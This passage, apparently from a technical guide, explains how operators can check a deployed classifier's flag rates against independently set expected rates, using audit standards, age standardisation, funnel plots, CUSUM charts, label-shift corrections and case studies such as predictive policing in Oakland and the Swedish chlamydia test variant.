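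ISA 520 notes that information may be more reliable if it comes from independent sources outside the company. It also tells auditors to consider whether a budget describes expected results or goals. A benefits agency should make the same distinction. If managers want a classifier to flag 5% of claims as doubtful, that 5% is a target, not evidence of how many claims are doubtful.

The expected rate must be precise enough to reveal an error that would matter. If a serious fault would lower a classifier's flag rate by three percentage points, an expected rate that could be off by five points is useless for finding it. According to the standard, the comparison may work better on separate sections of a business than on the whole business. The failure in Wolverhampton, for example, was obvious in that laboratory's rate but hardly visible in the national one.

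The higher the auditor judges the risk of a material error, the smaller the difference the auditor can accept without investigating. When a difference is too large, the auditor must ask management about it and obtain evidence that bears on the answer. When Welsh officials questioned Immensa's results, NHS Test and Trace asked about them but did not obtain such evidence.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which issues the standard, has proposed tightening it. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, summarises the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The acceptable difference could no longer exceed performance materiality, a limit that auditors set below the size of error that would mislead readers of the accounts. Auditors would also have to establish whether a larger difference is a misstatement. The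 IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for late 2027.

The operator of a classifier depends more heavily on the quality of the expected rate than an auditor does. An auditor who doubts a total can usually check the invoices, but the operator may have no correct answers to check.

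### Writing the expected rate down first

An operator should write down the expected rate, its source and the acceptable difference before looking at the classifier's output. People who have already seen the output tend to choose an expected rate close to it and then look for reasons why that rate is correct.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013). The researchers gave 59 auditors from one large firm, with four years' experience on average, a case about a manufacturer that reported a gross profit of $20.0 million, $1 million too much. All the auditors saw three years of earlier accounts and had to estimate what the current profit should be. At random, 31 of them also received the company's current figures before estimating, and the other 28 received them afterwards.

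Those who had seen the figures expected a profit of $19.7 million on average, close to the wrong total. The others expected $18.1 million. According to the researchers, a sensible calculation from the earlier accounts gave between $18 million and $18.8 million.

Auditors who saw the company's figures first were also worse at identifying why profit had risen. All the auditors were given five possible explanations, with the result of an audit test for each, and had to choose the most likely one. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Of the auditors who had formed their expectation first, 53.6% found the true cause, compared with 12.9% of those who had seen the figures first. The auditors who had seen the figures gave more weight to innocent explanations, such as cheaper raw materials.

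The study used a single case, based on a real audit, and a small group of participants, none of whom was monitoring a classifier. But it may understate the problem, because Pike and colleagues told everyone that a manager wanted the change investigated. In ordinary work, an auditor whose estimate is close to the reported figure might not investigate at all. However, nearly half of the participants who formed their expectation first still chose the wrong cause.

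Pike and colleagues call it circular reasoning to use the client's figure in the expectation meant to test it. ISA 520 does not expressly forbid this, though ACCA, an international body of accountants, takes the standard to require an "independent expectation". The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, proposes in *Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024) to bar auditors from basing an expectation on the company's own amount, a practice it calls "circular auditing".

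People who monitor a live system can hardly avoid seeing its flag rates, but they can write down the expected rates for the coming quarter before it starts. They can also ask someone who doesn't follow the daily figures to calculate them. A written record makes it harder to explain away a surprising total, as commentators did in 2006 when they attributed Sweden's falling infections to condoms and awareness campaigns.

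### Adjusting for the mix of cases

An expected rate for one group of cases may be wrong for another because the groups differ in age or in their reasons for being tested. Epidemiologists adjust for such differences using indirect standardisation. According to HealthKnowledge, a British public-health training resource, they take the rate for each age group in a reference population and multiply it by the number of local people in that age group. They then add up the results to get the number of events expected at the reference rates, and compare it with the number observed.

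Suppose that a classifier normally flags 5% of people under 40 and 30% of older people. In region C, 90% of the tested cases are under 40, and region D is evenly split. The expected flag rates are:

Region C: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 30% = 7.5%

Region D: 0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 30% = 17.5%

Region C's rate is less than half region D's, but nothing is wrong there. Now suppose the log shows 7.5% in region C and 12% in region D.

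| Per 1,000 cases | Region C | Region D |
|---|---|---|
| Cases under 40 | 900 | 500 |
| Expected flags among them (5%) | 45 | 25 |
| Cases aged 40 and over | 100 | 500 |
| Expected flags among them (30%) | 30 | 150 |
| **All expected flags** | **75** | **175** |
| Flags found | 75 | 120 |
| **Found ÷ expected** | **1.00** | **0.69** |

The adjusted comparison suggests investigating region D, where almost a third of the expected flags are missing. Someone who looked only at the raw rates would investigate region C instead, because its rate is lower.

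*Age-standardised rate*, from Australia's health statistics agency (AIHW), also gives a formula for turning the ratio back into a rate, which multiplies it by the overall rate in the reference population. If that overall rate is 15%, the adjusted rates are 15% for region C and 10.3% for region D.

These ratios compare each region with the reference population and are less reliable for comparing regions with each other. If the classifier begins to flag older people at half the normal rate everywhere, region C might have 60 of its 75 expected flags, a ratio of 0.80, while region D has 100 of 175, a ratio of 0.57. The same fault looks worse in region D because a larger share of the people there are old. An operator who has the flags broken down by age should therefore look at each age group as well as the total.

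Adjustment can correct only for recorded characteristics. For example, readers of the daily email about the Wolverhampton laboratory could not have used the email alone to adjust for symptoms.

A more serious problem arises when the reference rates come from the classifier being tested. Suppose a sound classifier would flag 40% of older people, but this one has flagged only 30% since deployment. The expected rate for region D should be 22.5%, but the operator calculates 17.5%, and the observed rate there is also 17.5%. Every other region matches its expected rate too, although the classifier flags too few older people in all of them. To find this fault, the operator needs reference rates from labelled cases, another instrument or an outside estimate of the base rate in each age group.

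### When the expected rate repeats the fault

An expected rate from outside the classifier can still have the same fault as the classifier if both are based on the same records. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examines a case of this in predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there.

Lum and Isaac used an algorithm that PredPol, a large American vendor, had published in a scientific journal. Each day the algorithm uses the type, place and time of past recorded crimes to predict the crime rate in every square of a grid over the city, and it flags the squares with the highest predictions for extra patrols. They ran it on drug-crime records from the police in Oakland, California, and counted how often it would have flagged each square during 2011.

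They then estimated the number of drug users in each square without relying on the police. To do this, they combined a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up, with the government's 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health.

In the police records, two clusters of neighbourhoods, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, but the survey-based estimate of drug use was fairly even across the city. Both clusters have largely non-white and low-income populations. The algorithm flagged the places that already had too many police records for their estimated drug use. Following it would have subjected Black people to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about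 the same in all three groups.

Taking expected rates from the records used to train a classifier can hide errors caused by those records. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug users, but police have recorded 200 offences in one and only one in the other. An algorithm that learns from those records will flag the first district far more often. An operator who takes the expected rates from the same records will expect this difference, so the system will appear to be working well. Only a source that counts drug users in some other way can show that the two districts should have had equal rates.

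Waiting for new records doesn't help, because the algorithm's flags influence what the police record. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm had sent patrols and fed the new total back into it. The algorithm's confidence that most crime was in the places it had flagged rose steadily. An operator who compared its forecasts with the following year's arrests would again see agreement, and would have some reason to think the check was independent because the data were new.

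These results come from a simulation. No patrol in Oakland followed the forecasts, and the 20% was an assumption. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that later investigated PredPol, points out that the study did not involve the company's actual predictions. The study therefore shows how the circle can arise, but not how strongly it operated in any real police force.

The survey is also open to question. Because it is national, the estimates for each square depend on people in Oakland using drugs at about the same rate as similar people elsewhere. Some respondents conceal drug use, though Lum and Isaac argue that people have far more reason to hide it from the police than from health researchers. The estimates also place drug users at their homes, which may not be where they use drugs. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most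 drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing.

These doubts affect the two main findings differently. If the survey had missed five out of six users in the heavily policed neighbourhoods and none elsewhere, that would explain a sixfold difference in arrests, but the difference is 200-fold, which leaves a factor of more than thirty. Denser population may explain some of the rest, since the figure compares numbers of arrests, but hardly all of it. The twofold difference in targeting between black and white people is less secure, because a much smaller bias in the survey could explain a good part of it.

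PredPol's defenders could also object that the company did not forecast drug crime. HRDAG reasonably answers that the study used drug crime because there is an outside survey to compare it with. For many other crimes, the best alternative to police records is the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which people say whether they have been victims, so it includes crimes that nobody reported to the police. But it gives national estimates, and Lum and Isaac found no representative record of crime at the local level. An operator checking burglary forecasts street by street would have no comparable survey. Reports from residents depend less on where officers patrol, but they vary with how much each neighbourhood trusts the police.

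## How large must a gap be before it means something?

A flag rate almost never equals the expected rate exactly, even when the classifier works and the expected rate comes from a good source. This month's cases may include more or fewer positives than usual by chance, and the expected rate may be wrong. The operator has to judge these separately, because collecting more cases reduces the uncertainty from chance but not the uncertainty about the expected rate.

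### Chance and doubt

In the earlier example, region B should have had a flag rate of 20% but showed 9%. If the log covers 500 cases, the operator expects 100 flags. The standard deviation measures how far such a count typically strays from its average. Here it is the square root of cases × expected rate × (1 − expected rate):

√(500 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 8.9

About 95% of the time, a working classifier produces a count within two standard deviations of 100, or roughly 82 to 118. The log contains 45 flags, which is six standard deviations below 100, so chance is not a credible explanation.

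With only 50 cases, the operator expects 10 flags, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Nine per cent of 50 is four or five flags, only about two standard deviations below the expected count. A working classifier would flag five or fewer in about one batch out of 20. This calculation assumes the cases are independent. If a laboratory receives samples from whole families or from a single outbreak, positives arrive in clusters and the count varies more than the calculation predicts.

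If the operator knows only that region B's base rate lies between 12% and 25%, the flag-rate formula gives an expected rate between 14% and about 24%. With 500 cases, the observed 9% is still three standard deviations below the lowest value in that range. With 50 cases, it is only one standard deviation below.

A flag rate of 16% would be much harder to interpret. If the base rate is 14.7%, the classifier is working as it should. If the base rate is 25%, the classifier is catching only 49% of positives instead of 80%. Another million outputs would not help the operator tell which is true. If the true base rate is 20%, sensitivity could fall from 80% to 50% before the flag rate dropped below 14%. The operator could detect the fault sooner only with a better estimate of the base rate.

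An expected rate based on past figures is also subject to chance. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the English health service set hospital trusts targets for reducing infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. It based each target on the trust's count in a single year, 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before, 23 in the baseline year, and then 40, 41 and 38. It failed its target three years running because its baseline year happened to be a good one. An average over several years would have been a fairer baseline.

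According to *Funnel plot control limits to identify poorly performing healthcare providers*, analysts usually estimate the benchmark from data and then ignore the uncertainty in that estimate. If region B's expected rate came from only 500 earlier cases, including that uncertainty would raise the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts from 8.9 to 12.6.

### Limits that depend on group size

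A funnel plot shows which groups have gaps too large to be explained by chance. In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004), the statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended it for comparing hospitals and similar institutions. To make one for a classifier, the operator plots each group as a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its flag rate on the vertical axis, and draws a horizontal line at the expected rate. The operator then calculates how far chance could move a working classifier's rate at each group size and draws those limits as curves above and below the line. The curves get closer together as groups get larger, forming the funnel shape that gives the plot its name.

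Analysts usually draw two pairs of limits. A working classifier stays within the inner pair 95% of the time and within the outer pair 99.8% of the time. These are 1.96 and 3.09 standard deviations from the expected rate. For an expected rate of 20%, they are:

| Cases in the group | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 2.5% to 37.5% |
| 500 | 16.5% to 23.5% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
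| 5,000 | 18.9% to 21.1% | 18.3% to 21.7% |

A rate of 15% is unremarkable in a group of 50, suspicious in a group of 500 and almost impossible by chance in a group of 5,000. Ranking groups by flag rate would hide this difference and tend to put the smallest groups at both ends. If groups have different expected rates, the operator can plot the ratio of found to expected flags instead of the flag rate.

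### When healthy groups differ by more than chance

The limits for large groups are so narrow that unimportant differences can cross them. Groups differ in unrecorded ways, so their flag rates vary more than chance alone would produce, even when the classifier works equally well in all of them. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues attribute it to several causes, including poor adjustment for case mix, local policy choices and real differences in quality.

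Suppose that the true expected rates of healthy regions vary around 20% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. In a region with 5,000 cases, chance adds a standard deviation of only 0.57 points. About six in ten healthy regions of that size would fall outside the 95% limits in the table. To correct for this, the operator combines the two sources of variation:

√(0.57² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 points

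The 95% limits then run from about 16% to 24% instead of 19% to 21%. They hardly change for a group of 50, because chance is the larger source of variation at that size. The corrected limits stay at least about four points from 20% on either side, however large the group is.

The correction can change whether the Swedish chlamydia figures look alarming. In the first half of 2006, counties using the Abbott or Roche test averaged about 10,900 tests each, and their positivity was 1.1 percentage points lower than in the other counties. For a single average county, that gap is about four standard deviations if chance is the only source of variation. If healthy counties ordinarily differed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the gap would be only about one standard deviation.

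The operator can estimate the ordinary variation from the groups themselves, first dividing each group's gap by its chance standard deviation and squaring the result. If chance is the only cause, these squares average about 1, and a much higher average indicates overdispersion. Faulty groups would inflate the estimate, making them harder to detect. To limit this, Spiegelhalter and colleagues first replace the most extreme values, for example the top and bottom tenth, with less extreme ones. That works if few groups are faulty, but not if the same fault affects half of them.

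The form of the correction matters too. One version adds a fixed amount of variation, as above, and another multiplies the chance variation by a constant. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied both to deaths after emergency admission at 168 hospital trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, where a later investigation found sustained excess deaths, fell outside the upper 99.8% limit with the additive correction but not with the multiplicative one. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on heart-surgery data from 41 hospitals. The methods found three outliers in total, but only one was found by all three methods.

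Widening the limits can therefore conceal real differences. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive-care units, warns that systematic differences may remain among units that fall within the widened limits. But narrow limits can cause false alarms. After the English doctor Harold Shipman was found to have murdered over 200 patients, a public inquiry asked whether statistics could have exposed him sooner. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that they could have, but that a pilot with only crude risk adjustment also flagged many other doctors, whose death rates had innocent explanations, such as looking after elderly patients in care homes.

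An operator can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing each group with its own past. This removes the effect of stable differences between groups, but it also hides any fault that was present from the start.

### Slow drift

A funnel plot treats each month separately, so a classifier can deteriorate for a long time without any one month crossing a limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from a 1954 paper by Page, adds up the evidence across months. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a physics paper that uses CUSUM, cites a 1971 proof by Lorden that the method detects a change almost as quickly as possible when false alarms are very rare.

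The operator first chooses the size of shift worth detecting, in standard deviations. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a hospital surveillance system that used two. To look for missing flags with that setting, the operator takes the number of standard deviations by which the month's count falls short, subtracts one and doubles the result. The operator then adds this score to a running total, which is never allowed to drop below zero. Without that floor, a run of good months could push the total far below zero, and a later fault would take longer to detect.

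Suppose that region B has 500 cases a month and sensitivity slowly declines:

| Month | Flags (100 expected) | Standard deviations short | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 88 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 86 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 85 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 84 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 84 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Every month is within the 95% limits. But with the commonly suggested thresholds of 3 for a warning and 5 for an alarm, the chart gives a warning in month 5 and an alarm in month 7. By then sensitivity has probably fallen from 80% to about 64%, assuming specificity and the base rate haven't changed.

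A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models by subgroup, measures this trade-off in 48 test runs covering 16 diseases, with an artificial shift halfway through each run. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also raised the average delay from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods and reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38. The average delays exclude the worst outcome, a shift that is never detected.

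The number of cases also varies from month to month, so a fixed threshold produces more false alarms in some months than in others. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), which applies a CUSUM to an image classifier, recommends recalculating the threshold during monitoring to keep the false-alarm rate constant.

### The cost of watching many groups

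If an operator checks 100 groups every month against 95% limits, about five will fall outside the limits each month even if the classifier works perfectly in all of them. That is about 60 false alarms a year, and staff who investigate them and find nothing will soon stop looking carefully.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared the change in MRSA infection rates at 168 trusts. Sixteen fell outside the 95% limits, when chance alone would put about eight there, so perhaps half of the apparent outliers were nothing unusual. They also criticise HealthGrades, an American rating service that used 90% limits and gave one star to 10–15% of hospitals. Chance would put 5% of ordinary hospitals in that category, so between a third and a half of the one-star ratings were probably undeserved.

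The simplest correction is to use wider limits. With 99.8% limits, 100 healthy groups produce one false alarm every five months instead of five every month. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reached a similar threshold with a different method, which aimed to keep false positives below 10% of all signals. The calculation usually gave a cut-off close to a probability of 0.001, the chance of falling below the lower 99.8% limit, so the hospital surveillance system adopted that figure.

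Wider limits miss more real faults. How many more depends on the check's statistical power, which is its probability of detecting a fault of a given size. Suppose sensitivity in region B falls from 80% to 60%, which lowers the flag rate from 20% to 16%. With 500 cases a month, the 95% limits have a 62% chance of detecting the fault in any one month, and the 99.8% limits have an 18% chance. The average wait for an alarm rises from about 1.6 months to 5.5. Wider limits make almost no difference to detecting the much larger fault in the original example, where only 9% of cases were flagged, because 45 flags out of 500 is far outside both sets of limits.

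The English hospital regulator faced this problem with a system that could monitor about 200,000 charts, one for each combination of hospital trust and patient group. At the 5% level, chance alone would have triggered about 10,000 alerts in every round. With the stricter threshold, and with rare conditions combined, the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. In 2009–10, about 30% of the mortality alerts the regulator handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan, so a good share of them had some substance.

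### Moving averages in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories have used patients' results to check their instruments for decades. They also test control samples with known values, but only at set times, so an instrument can go wrong between checks. In 1965 Hoffmann and Waid proposed a supplement called the "average of normals", in which the laboratory averages patients' results in or near the normal range and investigates if the average shifts. Like the flag-rate check, this method needs no labels.

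Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a modern version in *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program Integrating K-Means Department Stratification*, using 384,730 results from three identical instruments at a Beijing hospital. The instruments measured creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Starting at a random moment each day, the researchers added an artificial error to one instrument's results. The error was either 5.28 micromoles per litre, about 7% of the typical average, or twice that.

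The conventional method followed a moving average of all patients' results from the faulty instrument. The method compared with it left out departments with unusually high results. It also divided the faulty instrument's moving average by that of a second instrument, so that changes in the patients largely cancelled out.

| Error added | Method | Median results before first alarm | Alarm rate with the error | Alarm rate without it |
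|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.28 | One instrument | 34 | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| 5.28 | Ratio of two | 20 | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| 10.56 | One instrument | 20 | 27.1% | 6.9% |
| 10.56 | Ratio of two | 8 | 70.2% | 27.9% |

The alarm rates are shares of individual results, and they make the detection times less impressive. For the smaller error, the conventional method raised alarms almost as often without the error as with it, so many of its detections after 34 results were probably luck. The ratio method was clearly better at telling the two apart, but it raised many more false alarms, some of them because an error that had just ended was still affecting the moving average. The researchers chose settings that kept false alarms to 2% or less on earlier data, but the rate was well above that in later months. An operator who sets limits using last year's flag rates should also expect more false alarms than those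 rates suggest.

A flag rate needs far more cases than this, because a yes or no answer carries less information than a measurement. Region B would need roughly 750 cases for an 80% chance of revealing a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% with 95% limits. A closer laboratory equivalent of the flag rate is the percentage of patients whose result has changed implausibly since their previous test. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking this percentage and comparing it with a threshold.

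### Rare conditions and small groups

The rarer the condition, the less a complete failure changes the flag rate. In region B, a classifier that missed every positive case would flag 4% of cases instead of 20%, all of them false alarms, and the drop would be obvious within about 35 cases. If the base rate were 1%, the expected flag rate would be 5.75%, mostly false alarms, and the same failure would lower it only to 4.95%. The operator would need about 6,400 cases for an 80% chance of noticing. Even then, an error of one percentage point in the specificity estimate would change the expected flag rate by more than the failure would.

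If a classifier rarely raises false alarms, the expected number of flags in a small group can be so low that even zero flags would not be unusual. When an operator expects three flags, a working classifier produces none about 5% of the time. Zero is therefore within the 95% limits, which leave only 2.5% on each side. Zero flags falls below the lower 95% limit only when the operator expects at least four, and below the lower 99.8% limit only when the operator expects at least seven.

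The standard formulas for the limits are also less reliable at low counts. In *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, Seaton and Manktelow (2012) calculated how often a hospital performing exactly as expected would exceed the upper 95% limit. This should happen 2.5% of the time. For hospitals with 50 or fewer expected events, the median probability was 3.0% with one common formula and 1.2% with another.

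Combining small groups helps detect a fault only if the groups share it. Suppose ten groups like region B have 50 cases each. If sensitivity halves in all of them, each group has only about a 27% chance of falling below its lower 95% limit, but the combined 500 cases are almost certain to fall below theirs. If the classifier stops flagging anyone in just one group, that group's count of zero is unmistakable, but the combined total falls only from 100 to 90, which is well within chance variation.

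Wei and colleagues left out 46 hospital departments with fewer than 1,000 tests a year. For the ratio method, they also excluded 20 departments with higher creatinine results, including the kidney and intensive-care departments where the values were highest and most variable. A laboratory can do this because a faulty instrument shifts everyone's results, so the fault will still show in the remaining patients' results. But a classifier can fail for kidney patients alone, and that failure won't show in other patients' flag rates.

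## Has the model failed, or is the expectation wrong?

Even a gap far too large to be chance has two opposite readings. Region B's base rate was supposed to be 20%, but the classifier flagged only 9% of cases there. The earlier calculation trusted the base rate and concluded that sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 25%. Someone who trusts the classifier can keep its sensitivity and specificity instead, and solve the flag-rate formula for the base rate:

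**base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, the formula behind the HIV estimate described earlier. For region B it gives

(0.09 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.75 = 5.3%

Either the classifier is missing three-quarters of the positive cases, or the disease is about a quarter as common in the region as expected. The operator should stop using the classifier if the first is true, but nothing is wrong with it if the second is. Collecting more cases won't show which is true, and the same holds for any doubt about the expected rate.

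### Methods that trust the classifier

Machine-learning researchers have developed a family of methods based on the second reading. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces one with the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the model flags about 0.1% of patients. Then, during one week in January, it flags 5%.

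Their method assumes label shift, which here means that pneumonia may have become more common, but X-rays of people with pneumonia look the same as before, and so do X-rays of people without it. A classifier that hasn't changed will then flag the same share of each group as it did in training, so its old sensitivity and specificity still apply. For a yes/no classifier, the resulting estimate is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of classes by solving one equation per class. Earlier versions of the method appeared in other papers, including one from 2002 by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker on adjusting a classifier's outputs to a new base rate.

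The label shift assumption excludes the failure the operator is worried about. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the flag rate changes if and only if the base rate does. But if a new X-ray machine made healthy lungs look cloudy, the flag rate could also jump to 5%, and the method would report an epidemic. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that without some assumption about what has changed, "the task is impossible". Their experiments used pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and they created the shift by changing how common each class was. The results show that the estimates are good when the assumption is true, but not how often it is true of a classifier in use.

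In Sweden in 2006, the Abbott and Roche tests no longer worked as they had before. Anyone who assumed they did would have concluded that infections were falling, when they were probably rising.

The mistake can also make a faulty classifier worse. Lipton and colleagues use the new base rate to retrain the model, weighting each training case by its class's new share divided by its old share. If region B's classifier had been trained on data with a 20% base rate, each positive case would count as 0.27 of a case and each negative case as 1.18. A classifier that was already missing positives would learn to flag even fewer. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the model only when a shift has probably occurred, but this doesn't help if the evidence of a shift is the same low flag rate.

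### A third answer from the same 9%

Trusting the classifier can also mean assuming that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that a case with given inputs is as likely to be positive as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It would happen if fewer people with symptoms came to be tested, but each symptom remained as strong a sign of illness.

In region B, a healthy classifier's flags are right 80% of the time, and 5% of its unflagged cases are positive. In the simplest kind of covariate shift, both percentages stay the same. With 9% of cases flagged, the base rate is then 0.09 × 80% + 0.91 × 5%, or about 11.8%.

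| What the operator assumes has not changed | Base rate | Sensitivity | Positives missed per 1,000 cases | Positives among 100 unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity (label shift) | 5.3% | 80% | 11 | 1 |
| The meaning of a flag (covariate shift) | 11.8% | 61% | 46 | 5 |
| The base rate and specificity (failure) | 20% | 25% | 150 | 16 |

All three rows give a flag rate of exactly 9%. The formula has three unknowns (the base rate, sensitivity and specificity), and the log provides only the flag rate, so the operator has to get two of the unknowns from somewhere else.

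The direction of causation can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift suits problems where the inputs cause the outcome. In an epidemic, a cough becomes a much stronger sign of pneumonia than usual, so covariate shift would be the wrong assumption. If an unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, neither assumption is strictly true, although label shift may still be a fair approximation.

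### What the inputs can add

The log usually contains the classifier's inputs as well as its outputs, so the operator can test for label shift without any new labels. In a test described by Lipton and colleagues, the operator estimates the new base rate, then reweights the old labelled cases to match that rate. If label shift is the right explanation, the inputs of the reweighted cases should look like those of the new cases.

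Suppose one input is whether the patient has a fever, and 60% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases have one. At a base rate of 20%, 20% of all patients should have a fever. At a base rate of 5.3%, only 12.7% should. If about 13% of the patients logged in region B have a fever, a real fall in the base rate becomes more believable. If 20% still do, the base rate probably didn't fall.

A fixed classifier gives the same answers to the same inputs. If it used to flag 20% of cases and now flags 9%, but the inputs as a whole look just as they did before, then somebody has changed the classifier or one of its settings.

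A negative estimate is also informative. If region B's flag rate were 3%, the correction would give a base rate of −2.7%. A base rate can't be negative, so if there are enough cases to rule out chance, the assumed specificity or sensitivity must be wrong. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which is sensible when retraining a model, but a monitoring team that did the same would lose evidence of the error.

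Comparing inputs doesn't work when a fault makes positive cases look exactly like negative ones, as the Swedish variant did on the Abbott test. The operator then needs a second instrument or verified labels. Labels for unflagged cases are particularly useful because 100 of them should contain about one positive if the base rate has fallen and 16 if the classifier has failed (last column of the table). Labels for flagged cases would hardly help, because about half of the flags are correct either way (47% and 56%).

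### Six explanations for too few flags

A region known to be high-risk can receive few high-risk labels for at least six possible reasons. These include several ways the classifier can fail and several ways the base rate can be wrong, and the operator can look for different evidence of each.

The current cases may differ in some recorded way, such as age, from the cases used to set the expected rate. If a difference in age explains the whole gap between the flag rate and the expected rate, the flag rate will be normal within each age group, and standardising for age, as described earlier, will close the gap. A gap that remains within every age group needs another explanation.

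Selection into testing is harder to see, because the people who reach the classifier may differ from the rest of the region in ways that nobody records. Suppose that region B has 10,000 residents, 2,000 of them ill, and that half of the ill go straight to hospital without being scored. Of the 9,000 people who are scored, 1,000 are ill, so the base rate for the classifier's cases is 11.1%, even though 20% is correct for the region. A classifier that is working properly would flag 13.3% of these cases. To detect this kind of selection, the operator can take a list of residents known to be ill, such as hospital admissions, and count how many were never scored.

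*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways selection arises in hospitals. Doctors may consult an algorithm only for difficult cases, or only for the kinds of patient they think it works well for. They may use it too early in a hospital stay, or for outpatients when its makers intended it for inpatients. Patients may also join or leave a hospital because of how it uses the algorithm. Any of these patterns can change without a change to the software.

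A real fall in risk should show up in measures that don't depend on the classifier. Hospital admissions for the disease should fall, and so should the positivity rate of a different test in a similar population, which did not happen in Sweden.

Missing or differently recorded inputs can lower the flag rate without any change in the patients or the program. A clinic may stop entering blood pressure, and the software may fill each gap with a normal value. Or a laboratory may start reporting blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, which turns a worrying 180 into a 10. The sign is a sudden change in one input, such as more blanks, more copies of the same value or a jump in the average. If blanks are the cause, the flag rate should still be normal among comparable cases with complete records.

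If the cause is a coding fault or a wrong setting, the inputs will be normal and the outputs wrong. The operator can run stored cases through the previous version of the program, or through a separately written copy, and compare the answers. The operator can also check when the problem began, since a fault introduced by an update starts the same day. In Wolverhampton the fault was a wrong threshold, so applying the correct threshold to the stored readings would have changed many results from negative to positive.

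A model may also have learned to predict the wrong thing. It then passes all the earlier tests, because its inputs are complete, its code runs as written and it predicts its own target accurately. The operator can find this fault by comparing people who have the same score, using a measure of what the score is supposed to represent. If people in region B are sicker than people elsewhere with the same score, the model underestimates their need.

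More than one of these explanations may be true at once. A poor region may have few clinics, so fewer of its ill residents are tested, and those who are tested have less detailed medical records. Finding one cause is therefore a reason to stop looking only if it is large enough to explain the whole gap.

### When treatment makes a good model look bad

Even the eventual outcomes may not resolve this uncertainty, because organisations try to help the people they flag, and if the help works, fewer of the predicted events occur. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Research cited in the paper found that TREWS reduced hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Each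 patient whom the antibiotics saved from septic shock then looks like a false alarm. The paper calls this effect of a prediction on its own outcome "performativity".

Suppose the classifier in region B predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. Without follow-up appointments, 200 in every 1,000 would return. A healthy classifier flags 160 of them, along with 40 patients who would not have returned. If follow-up appointments prevent half of the returns among flagged patients, 80 of the 160 still return, as do the 40 the classifier missed. The hospital records 120 returns, or 12%.

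An operator who used that 12% as the base rate would expect a flag rate of 14%. The classifier would still flag 20% of patients, as it should, but would appear to raise too many alarms. Only 40% of flagged patients would return, compared with 80% if nobody had treated them.

The same arithmetic can help to separate a failing classifier from a real fall in risk:

| Per 1,000 patients in region B | Flagged | Would return without help | Do return |
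|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy classifier | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Sensitivity falls to 25% | 90 | 200 | 175 |
| Base rate falls to 5.3% | 90 | 53 | 32 |

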